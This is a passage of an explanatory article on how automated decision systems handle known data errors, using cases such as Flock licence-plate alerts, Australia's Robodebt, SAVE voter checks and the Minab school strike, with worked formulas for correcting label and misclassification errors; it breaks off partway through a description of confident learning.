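# AI decision systems and imperfect data: designing for known errors, uncertainty and human review

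## How records come to differ from the facts

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a case from data that people have stored or sensors have captured. Banks use such systems to grant loans, welfare agencies to check claims, and police forces to pick out cars in traffic. Some systems apply fixed rules, and others use a model fitted to past cases. Both work from a record, the stored data about a case, which may differ from the facts. Any such difference is a misrepresentation, whether accidental or deliberate. Operators can rarely remove all misrepresentations, but they often know something about where they occur, how common they are and in which direction they skew the data. They can use that knowledge when they build the system, report its results, decide which cases a person should handle, and correct the records afterwards.

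### The licence plate case

In June 2026 four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a journalist at the car site The Drive, as he backed out of a parking space in Plymouth, Minnesota. He was testing a Range Rover owned by its manufacturer, and the officers believed its plates were stolen. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder traces the error to a photo shoot in Los Angeles, where a crew had misplaced the plate of another car in the same fleet.

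That plate was 34 03 DTM. According to The Drive's *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*, police file a lost plate as stolen because whoever finds it could put it on another car. A Los Angeles sheriff's station did so but left out the two middle digits, typing 34 DTM. The entry went into the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police use across the country. Plymouth's police chief told CBS News, in *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen*, that the entry was made on 24 June. Flock Safety, a company whose roadside cameras photograph passing plates, checks its readings against the same database. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in much smaller type. The cameras flagged his car twice in about two days. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with plates of the same pattern around Minnesota that week.

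Accounts differ on what the camera software did with the small digits. Feder first wrote that it had failed to register them. Flock's communications chief, Josh Thomas, later told him that the software had not misread anything. He said the system sends an alert for any plate that contains the listed characters, because police often start from a partial plate. Thomas added, in an interview quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026), that a full-size 10 would have made no difference. Flock has an interest in that version, though Plymouth's police chief also told Feder that the system had done what police asked of it. The 10 was legible in a photograph the officers had, but they missed it.

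The case illustrates the basic vocabulary. The *input* is the data a system takes in for one decision, here the photograph and the database entry. A *model* turns input into output, and Flock's model turns a photograph into characters. Models that read text generally learn from examples, such as pictures of plates paired with the characters on them. A *label* is the answer attached to an example, or a category attached to a stored case, such as "stolen". The model also gives a *score*, a number for how strongly the input supports its output. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave the example of the plate FEDER: if the model gives 99% to each of the first four letters and only 80% to the last, the system sends no alert. The *threshold* is the level a score must reach. Langley would not disclose Flock's. The *decision*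 is the action that follows, and Plymouth involved two, the software's alert and the officers' stop. Flock told CBS News that an alert should never be the whole basis for a stop.

If Flock's account is right, no threshold could have protected Feder, because the score measures how well the characters match the photograph, and these did match. No step in the process checked whether 34 DTM was a complete plate.

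The Plymouth officers worked out the mistake within about an hour, but they could not correct another agency's entry. They advised Feder to leave the car at home in case the next town's police stopped him too. The entry was now a known misrepresentation, meaning one that an operator is aware of before the next decision.

### Kinds of misrepresentation

The most extensive public list of similar incidents is the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is not neutral, since it is suing two cities over their cameras, but it attributes only about a third of its cases to machine misreadings. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. The list includes examples of several kinds of error described below.

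- *Measurement error*: a device or a person captures a value wrongly. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and police jailed an innocent driver for several hours.
- *Wrong label*: a case carries the wrong category or answer. The Los Angeles plate was lost, and the database listed it as stolen.
- *Proxy*: a measured quantity takes the place of the one that matters, as when a hospital uses the cost of care for the need of care. A camera capture places a car on a road, and an officer in Denver wrongly took such captures as evidence that a woman had committed a series of thefts.
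- *Missing value*: part of the record is absent. The database accepted 34 DTM without its middle digits.
- *Unrepresentative selection*: the cases in the data differ from the cases about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of the incidents the institute analysed, but it found them in press and court records, where a stop at gunpoint is more likely to appear than a polite one.
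- *Out-of-date record*: the entry was true once. In Hercules, California, police held two brothers at gunpoint in a rental car that had been stolen and recovered, because nobody had updated the list.
- *Joined records*: data about two people end up under one name. In Redmond, Washington, the system linked a suspect's car to his father, and officers detained the father.
- *Deliberate falsification*: someone makes the record false on purpose. A thief who fixes another car's plates to a stolen one does this to every camera on the route, and an attacker can do it to the examples from which a model learns, which is known as poisoning.

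A single record can fall under several of these headings, as the Los Angeles entry did. The distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ. A sharper camera reduces measurement error, but it would not have helped the brothers in Hercules, because the camera had read their plate correctly.

### Random and systematic error

Random error scatters around the true value with no preferred direction, while systematic error leans one way or affects some groups more than others. In Roseville, California, the city's cameras keep reading an 8 on one resident's license plate as a 9, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. More photographs of that car would repeat the error rather than cancel it out.

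Suppose two roadside sensors repeatedly measure the speed of a car travelling at exactly 50 km/h. Each sensor's readings vary independently, with a standard deviation of about 4 km/h. Sensor A is right on average, while sensor B reads 3 km/h too high. The typical error of the average of *n* readings is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*), where *b* is the sensor's bias and *s* is the standard deviation, so taking more readings shrinks only the second term.

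| Readings averaged | Typical error, sensor A (km/h) | Typical error, sensor B (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 3.0 |

Sensor B does more harm than the last column suggests, because more data has made its wrong answer look more certain. After 400 readings, its average is about 53 km/h, and the usual 95% margin is only 0.4 km/h either way. That margin accounts only for scatter, and the true speed lies far outside it.

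An overall average can also hide a high error rate in one group. For example, software might read 100,000 plates, of which 1,000 have an unusual layout, and misread 40% of the unusual plates and 0.6% of the others. It would make 994 mistakes in all, and its operator could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Collecting more readings in the same proportions would measure the 40% error rate for drivers with unusual plates more precisely, but would not lower it.

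A different kind of data, called a validation sample, does help. It is a small set of cases whose true values someone has established independently of the record. Twenty passes by a car known to be travelling at 50 km/h would normally be enough to reveal sensor B's error.

### Errors in training data and errors in the input

Training data are the past cases from which a model learns, and errors in them shape the model itself. Suppose that the people who labelled the pictures of New Jersey manufacturer plates had left out the small digits each time. The model would learn to drop those digits, and would do so for every such car it met, however clean the plate and however good the photograph. Random slips in the labels do less damage, since they tend to cancel out over many examples, although the model then needs more examples to reach the same accuracy. (In machine learning the phrase "training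 error" usually has another meaning, the rate at which a model gets its own training examples wrong. A model that has faithfully learned faulty labels can have a training error of zero.)

An error in the live input spoils the current decision but doesn't change the model. Mud on a number plate, for example, may cause one false reading without affecting the next car's. Correcting an input fixes the next decision, but a corrected training label has no effect until someone retrains the model.

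A wrong record can still do wide damage if many decisions draw on it. Feder's case involved no known fault in any training data, yet one entry exposed every car in the fleet with that pattern of plate, in every town whose police used the list. Out-of-date records can also cause repeated errors. Jalopnik's *Cops Ticket Insured Driver For Having No Insurance Because Flock Said So* describes how police in Georgia ticketed a student for driving her new car uninsured, although she showed them a valid insurance card. Police in a neighbouring county stopped her the next day for the same reason. The article blames an out-of-date insurance database.

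### Accuracy measured against faulty records

An evaluator measures a system's accuracy by comparing its outputs with answers assumed to be correct, which usually come from records. If the records are wrong, the evaluator is measuring the system's agreement with them rather than its accuracy.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 cars, a police list shows 40 as stolen, but only 30 are still missing. The owners of the other ten have their cars back, and nobody has updated the list. System A relies on the list alone and flags all 40 cars, while System B also checks with the owners and flags only the 30.

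| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against the list | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy measured against the facts | 99% | 100% |
| Flagged cars that are not stolen | 10 of 40 | 0 of 30 |

An evaluator who trusts the list will prefer system A, even though a quarter of the drivers it flags have done nothing wrong. The evaluator will also mark system B down for the ten cases where it was right and the list was wrong.

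The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined the police department's automated licence plate readers. In August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but investigators then found that the cars were not stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People Because License Plate Readers Flagged Their*. The review attributed this to "inaccurate or outdated information". A test of the cameras would count all 161 alerts as successes because the plates matched. The figure covers the department's whole plate-reader programme, not just Flock's cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*.

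A high accuracy figure can also be misleading when a system searches for something rare. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, applied Flock's claimed 99% accuracy to 20 billion scans a month and calculated 200 million mistakes. Langley, responding to the same calculation in his interview with The Drive, correctly objected that it does not give the rate of false alerts, because most misread plates match nothing on any list. But the share of alerts that are false can still be far higher than 1%. As an example with otherwise invented figures, a million readings at 99% accuracy would include 10,000 misreadings. If one in 500 of those matched a wanted plate, there would be 20 false alerts. If only eight wanted cars drove past, about 71% of the alerts would be false.

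The Roseville Police Department found that 1,011 of its 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, about 71%, were misreads. None of the misreads led to a stop, because staff compare each image with the list before anyone acts. Flock attributed the result partly to older hardware and to cameras mounted higher and further from traffic than it recommends, so other towns may have lower error rates.

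Langley says officers question fewer than one alert in a million. That count treats every unquestioned alert as correct, but police in Plymouth did not question their alert before making the stop. Oak Park, Illinois, instead tracked what happened after stops prompted by Flock alerts. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver in a third or more of those stops because of a problem with the data. The Institute for Justice found no other jurisdiction that regularly publishes such errors.

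## When an organisation already knows its data is wrong

Police in Oak Park know roughly how often a plate alert leads them to stop the wrong driver. Other operators know less about their errors, or know different things. There are four grades of knowledge about an error in the data (its existence, direction, rate and location), and each makes a different response possible. A hypothetical housing office holds 10,000 household records and uses them to decide which families qualify for a larger flat.

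| Grade | What the office knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some records give the wrong number of people | Warn staff and start looking for errors |
| Direction | Wrong records nearly always give too few people, because families are slow to report births | Rely on approvals and doubt refusals |
| Rate | About 400 records (4%) are wrong | Estimate how many families it wrongly refuses |
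| Location | 300 of the 400 are among the 1,000 records that nobody has updated for three years | Check those records first |

Knowing where the errors are saves the most work. Staff who check records at random must open about 25 to find one error, but only three or four if they check the 1,000 old records. The known location can be a group of records, as here, or a single record, such as the Los Angeles plate entry once the Plymouth officers had worked out what was wrong with it.

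An operator can have one grade without another. The office might know which records to distrust without ever having measured how many are wrong.

### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), considers a different case, that of autonomous military systems. These systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used. Such data are hard to get in war. Holland Michel concludes that the systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which are the known unknowns of the title. An operator in this position has at most the lowest grade of knowledge, knowing that errors will come but not their form, direction, rate or location.

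Two examples in *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about the report, show the difference between a known misrepresentation and a known unknown. If tests reveal that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, the error is a known misrepresentation, and soldiers can watch for it. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and no test has ever produced that error, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. Until someone discovers the error, it is a known unknown, and only general caution can guard against it.

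In each of the following cases, somebody had foreseen the error, though after a disaster an organisation may be tempted to describe an error of the first sort as unforeseeable.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, widely called Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went along. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment approving a settlement with the people affected, the system averaged a person's income from tax office data over the fortnights under review and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the difference suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures. If the person did not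 send enough evidence, the system treated the average as correct and raised a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To calculate the debt this average would produce, the table uses an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

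| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not relevant | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, although the person reported everything truthfully and the tax record is correct. The system creates the error by treating an annual total as evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight.

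A person's average income for the whole year lies between their average while in work and their average while on benefit. For anyone who earned less while on benefit, the yearly average therefore overstates income in the fortnights the system was checking. This was true of Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede in 2019. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year, then stopped to study on a student benefit.

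The government could also have estimated how often the assumption of steady income was false. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, did so for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, using data from the Department of Social Services. He reports in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5% on the main unemployment and student benefits and 5–10% on parenting payments. The assumption therefore failed for at least nine in ten of the people with earnings. The share of debts that were false could be different, because an uneven income does not always change the benefit due.

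Officials had warnings before the Robodebt scheme began. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach quotes the Royal Commission's account of these warnings. In late 2014 the department's lawyers doubted that averaging tax data to calculate debts was consistent with the law, and separate policy advice pointed out that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, yet the scheme ran for another two and a half years. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

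What officials had known remained in dispute for years. In 2021 Justice Murphy wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to the minister and senior public servants, but he saw little evidence that they had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and the applicants added a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, but no court ever tried the question of what each official had known.

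### The SAVE citizenship checks

The US government set up SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) about 40 years ago to check the immigration status of noncitizens seeking public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

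Social Security records may still list someone as a noncitizen if they became a citizen after their status was last recorded. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reports that the agency that runs SAVE acknowledged in a fact sheet, since taken down, that the system might not confirm the citizenship of people whom Social Security records did not list as citizens. The agency told states to complete any further steps SAVE required before removing such people from the rolls. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the groups most at risk are naturalised citizens, people who became citizens automatically as children when their parents naturalised, and citizens born abroad.

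The government therefore knew that errors existed, which way they leaned and which groups they were likely to affect. It had not published an error rate, as the organisations challenging the system told the Supreme Court. Partial figures come from places that followed up their results. Texas ran 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. The state later found that about 20% of these were citizens and reinstated them. The true share may be higher, because counties removed anyone who did not reply within 30 days, some of whom may also have been citizens.

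In Maricopa County, Arizona, the county recorder used SAVE to flag 207 voters, of whom 60 had cast ballots. The county attorney found that eight of the 60 were noncitizens and the other 52 (87%) were eligible, according to KJZZ's *Mayes* (2026). People who have voted are not a random sample of those flagged, so the 87% figure may not hold for the remaining 147. Two weeks before the November election, the recorder still listed 24 of the 52 as "not eligible". A fault in driver's licence data, which a previous recorder had identified in 2024, had affected all 24. The county restored some voters only after the state attorney general sued, Human Rights Watch says.

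In June 2026 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded system, finding that it violated privacy, social security and administrative law. Weeks later a judge in Florida ordered the government to keep it available to four states. On 25 September the Supreme Court stayed the Washington injunction, which lets the government use the system while the case continues. Federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election but allows inquiries into individuals. The majority reasoned that the injunction hindered those inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had not considered the harm the system might do in the meantime.

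In SAVE's defence, the US solicitor general told the court that the system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,270. Even if every flag were false, SAVE would have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of those voters. Homeland Security News Wire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* calls the system "highly imperfect", but argues that it gives election officials one more tool, which state and federal laws narrowly limit, and that it has contributed to useful audits in Utah, Georgia and an Arizona county. A Justice Department spokesperson quoted in *How Trump's noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026) argued that close elections are common and that each illegal ballot cancels out a citizen's vote. The same article cites a Reuters count of just 129 federal prosecutions of noncitizens for illegal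 voting since 1996.

The low share of voters flagged is evidence against mass disenfranchisement, but it is little guide to how far to trust a flag, just as a plate reader's accuracy is little guide to how far to trust an alert. A better defence is that a flag only opens an inquiry, but whether that is true depends on what happens when a voter does not respond. Texas counties removed voters who did not respond. Utah sent more than 4,000 such voters ballots for federal races only, according to Human Rights Watch. As under Robodebt, a doubtful record led to a decision because the person had not replied.

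### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but by late September the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its full investigation. Most of what follows comes from anonymous officials.

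Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike range from more than 150 to 182. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175. Reports based on Iranian state media disagree on whether 168 is the total or only the number of children. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives 168 dead in all, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a state media count of 168 children and 14 teachers.

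The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency still classified it as part of the base. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, the Los Angeles Times reports, but in a system not connected to the main database from which the military draws its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Congress's audit office pointed out its deficiencies in 2020, and the replacement is years late.

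The military knew that its target records could be out of date, and one analyst had noted changes at this particular site, but the strike still went ahead. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed repeated warnings in the target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

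The role of AI is disputed. Central Command prepared its target lists with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part, and that the outdated entry passed through Maven without anyone verifying it. Just Security argues that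 even if AI did not create the error, it may have given an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

These accounts agree that the mistake began in the old record, but differ on whether the people using it were warned. CNN's sources say officials saw alerts and went ahead. Officials told Bloomberg that staff relied on the software to flag possible errors. Both could be true of different people or different tools, and the unreleased investigation may settle the question.

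### From knowledge to duty

In all three cases, critics say the organisation should have acted on what it knew. Their argument can be set out in steps.

1. The operator knows, before it decides, that some of the records it uses are wrong.
2. Some of those records will lead to decisions that seriously harm people.
3. The operator can prevent much of this harm at a cost that is small by comparison.
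4. The people at risk usually cannot prevent it, because they cannot see the record or learn of it too late.
5. Anyone who can foresee serious harm from their own activity, and can prevent it cheaply when the victims cannot, ought to do so.
6. In an automated system the precaution has to be part of the design, because the software will treat the next case as it treated the last.
7. The operator therefore ought to design the system to allow for the error.

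The fifth premise is a moral principle, while the others are factual claims that may hold in some cases but not others. Robodebt fits the fourth well. Justice Murphy described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and benefit recipients, some of whom had to look for payslips that were years old. The Minab strike is relevant to the third and sixth. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir gave Maven the ability after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and this has already caught some anomalies. If so, the check was technically possible. Before the strike, some staff had assumed that the software was already doing this check, while the company regarded the data as the government's responsibility. A design that allows for known error therefore has to assign the check to someone.

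The law supports only parts of the argument, and a moral duty to design for known error does not automatically give anyone a right to sue. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the US had failed to do so at Minab. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind the mission. In the Robodebt case, Justice Murphy held that a government must make sure a debt has a legal basis before demanding payment, but he doubted that it owed recipients a duty of care under the law of negligence.

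The first premise has to cover what the operator could easily find out as well as what it knows. Otherwise, an organisation can escape the duty by not measuring its errors, or by keeping a warning out of the papers that decision-makers read, as happened with the Cabinet proposal for Robodebt. Whiteford needed only data the government already held, and the Minab analyst had recorded the remarks seven years before the strike.

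#### "All data is imperfect"

An organisation need not wait for perfect data before it automates decisions. Every large set of records contains errors, so a duty triggered by their mere existence would apply to every operator and might forbid every automated decision. The duty described above avoids this problem because it grows with how much the operator knows about the errors and how much harm they could cause. An operator that knows only that errors exist has reason to take a validation sample. If it knows where they are, it has reason to check those cases before acting on them.

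A check is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the check will prevent a wrong decision, *L* is the loss from that decision and *c* is the cost of the check. In the Robodebt example, the false debt was A$5,850. If it cost A$100 to obtain fortnightly earnings from an employer, the check would pay for itself if more than about one such debt in 58 was false. For the housing office, phoning each of the 1,000 families with old records might be worth the cost, but phoning all 10,000 might not be. The rule is harder to apply to a vote or a life, which have no agreed price, but a high *L* can justify a check even when *p* is small.

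#### "Delay also harms"

Checking takes time, and delay can cause harm. Planners of the attack on Iran wanted to paralyse its military before it could respond, so a slower attack might have led to deaths elsewhere. An election has a fixed date, and officials cannot easily take back an ineligible vote once they have counted it. The rule can account for delay by adding the harm it causes, *d*, so that the operator should check when *p* × *L* is greater than *c* + *d*. The laws of war make a similar allowance. Just Security notes that what is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available.

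In these three cases, however, *d* was smaller than it looked. The Minab building did not move, and it had been a school for about a decade, so analysts could have corrected the record long before anyone planned the attack. The check became urgent because it was left until the final days. Robodebt pursued supposed overpayments dating back as far as 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and a few more weeks would have made little difference to the public finances. With voter rolls, the deadline is a reason for care as well as speed, since a citizen whom officials wrongly mark as ineligible in October may have no time to correct the error. If operators know which cases are doubtful, they can also limit the delay to those.

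The objection is strongest when the facts change faster than anyone can check them, as with a moving vehicle. The operator may then have to act on a record it distrusts. If it knows the direction and rate of the error, it can still allow for the error in its calculations.

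## Correcting for errors of known size

An operator that knows how often its records are wrong can correct a total without identifying which records are wrong. To do so, it needs an error model, an explicit statement of how records may differ from the facts. The error models in this section give each kind of error a probability. An operator that can list the possible errors but not their probabilities can still work out worst-case bounds, which the next section covers.

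### The misclassification formula

Suppose each of the housing office's 10,000 records has a yes/no label for whether the family is overcrowded, and 1,200 of the labels (12%) are a yes. The *false positive rate*, *a*, is the share of families with enough room whose label is a yes. The *false negative rate*, *b*, is the share of overcrowded families whose label is a no. If *t* is the true share of overcrowded families, the yes labels are made up of overcrowded families with a correct label, *t*(1 − *b*), and other families with a wrong one, (1 − *t*)*a*. So

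observed rate = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a* = *a* + *t*(1 − *a* − *b*)

and solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 5% and *b* = 20%, the true rate is 7% divided by 75%, or 9.3%. If *a* is really 10%, the same records give 2% divided by 70%, or 2.9%.

| | *a* = 5% | *a* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overcrowded families labelled yes | 747 | 229 |
| Other families labelled yes | 453 | 971 |
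| All families labelled yes | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Overcrowded families labelled no | 187 | 57 |
| Estimated number of overcrowded families | 933 | 286 |

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. When few cases are truly positive, the false positive rate matters most, because there are many more negative cases to misclassify. A one-point rise in *a* lowers the 9.3% estimate by 1.2 points, while a one-point rise in *b* raises it by about 0.1. If *a* were above 12%, the formula would give a negative number of families, a sign that the assumed rate does not fit these records.

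Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It corrects the total but does not show which families have the wrong label. The office can still use it to work out how far to trust a label. In the first column of the table, a family labelled yes has a 62% chance of being overcrowded (747 of 1,200), and a family labelled no has a 2% chance (187 of 8,800).

The total can also be nearly right while many labels are wrong. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used software to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and the software flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation sample of 200 skills, it caught 52 of the 63 with flaws and cleared 129 of the 137 without. The formula gives a corrected total of 26.5%, close to the flagged share because the missed flaws and false alarms almost cancel out. Even so, about 9% of skills would have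 the wrong label. Because the sample is small, uncertainty about the two error rates alone puts a margin of about five percentage points on either side of the 26.5%.

### When the formula breaks down

The denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, measures how much a label reveals about the truth. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels assigned by coin toss. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the labels are better than random guesses. As the denominator approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies small errors in the other numbers.

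*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model checking the work of automated transaction agents reported no defects in one dataset, although it was known to miss most defects. A checker that can't detect a certain defect will report zero whether the defect is rare or common, so only checks by people can put a limit on the true rate.

As with the plate alerts, many of the yes labels can be wrong when a condition is very rare, even if the labeling is good. At one true case in 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the yes labels wrong, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, calls a corrected count meaningless when true cases are that rare. The study instead applied the correction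 formula only to reports that a first search had picked out, where the true rate was about 78%. An operator looking for something rare can often do the same, as long as it also samples the cases that the first search left out.

Error rates measured on one group may not hold for another, and assuming that they do can lead to serious mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, using a third model to mark their responses. Judged by the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

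| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marks without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The marker was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The value of 1 − *a* − *b* was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using one set of error rates for both models made the result less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval did not reflect the added error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

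Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − *a* − *b* for each group and checking whether the values differ, but this check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind when the two models were almost level. A housing office that measures its errors in one district and applies the rates to another takes the same risk. Researchers sometimes take it knowingly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews of scientific papers, then used those rates for comparisons between human reviews. The study describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

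### Training on labels with known errors

An office that knows its error rates can also allow for them when it trains a model on its labels. It starts from a *transition matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label.

| | Recorded no | Recorded yes |
|---|---|---|
| Truly no | 95% | 5% |
| Truly yes | 20% | 80% |

The table is larger when there are more than two possible labels, but the idea is the same. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) described two ways to use the table. Both change the *loss*, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label.

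*Forward correction* adjusts the model's prediction for known label errors before comparing it with the label. Suppose the model gives a family a 90% chance of being overcrowded, but the recorded label is no. Without correction, the loss is −ln(0.10), or 2.30, which pushes the model strongly towards the recorded answer. With correction, the probability of a recorded yes is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%. The probability of a recorded no is therefore 27.5%, and the loss falls to 1.29, so the model is penalised less for disagreeing with a label that is often wrong.

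*Backward correction* leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss, using the inverse of the matrix. In the same example the uncorrected losses are 2.30 for a no and 0.11 for a yes. The corrected losses are

- for a recorded no: (0.80 × 2.30 − 0.05 × 0.11) / 0.75 = 2.45
- for a recorded yes: (0.95 × 0.11 − 0.20 × 2.30) / 0.75 = −0.48

The average loss comes out right even though one of the corrected losses is negative. A truly overcrowded family is recorded as "no" 20% of the time and "yes" 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.2 × 2.45 − 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.11, the same as with a correct label. The 0.75 is again 1 − *a* − *b*, so this method also becomes unstable when labels are poor.

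In theory, both corrections lead to the same model as clean labels would, given unlimited data. In the 2016 experiments, forward correction often did better, perhaps because the inverse matrix can contain both very large and very small numbers. The quality of the matrix mattered more than the choice of correction. On a set of pictures in 100 categories of 500 each, having to estimate the matrix from the data removed most of the benefit. A matrix for 100 labels has 10,000 entries, and many of them describe mistakes that rarely occur.

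The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Real errors often depend on the case, and may be more likely for number plates with an unusual layout or families who have just had a baby. The 2016 paper left this problem open. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes later attempts to estimate a matrix that varies from case to case, and alternatives such as giving doubtful examples less weight. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) still uses the original corrections as the baseline.

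### Confident learning

*Confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the individual labels that are probably wrong. It has four steps.

1. Split the records into parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model scores a record it has learned from.
2. For each label, average the scores that records with that label received for it. This average becomes the threshold for the label.
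3. If a record's score for a different label reaches that label's threshold, count the record as a likely error.
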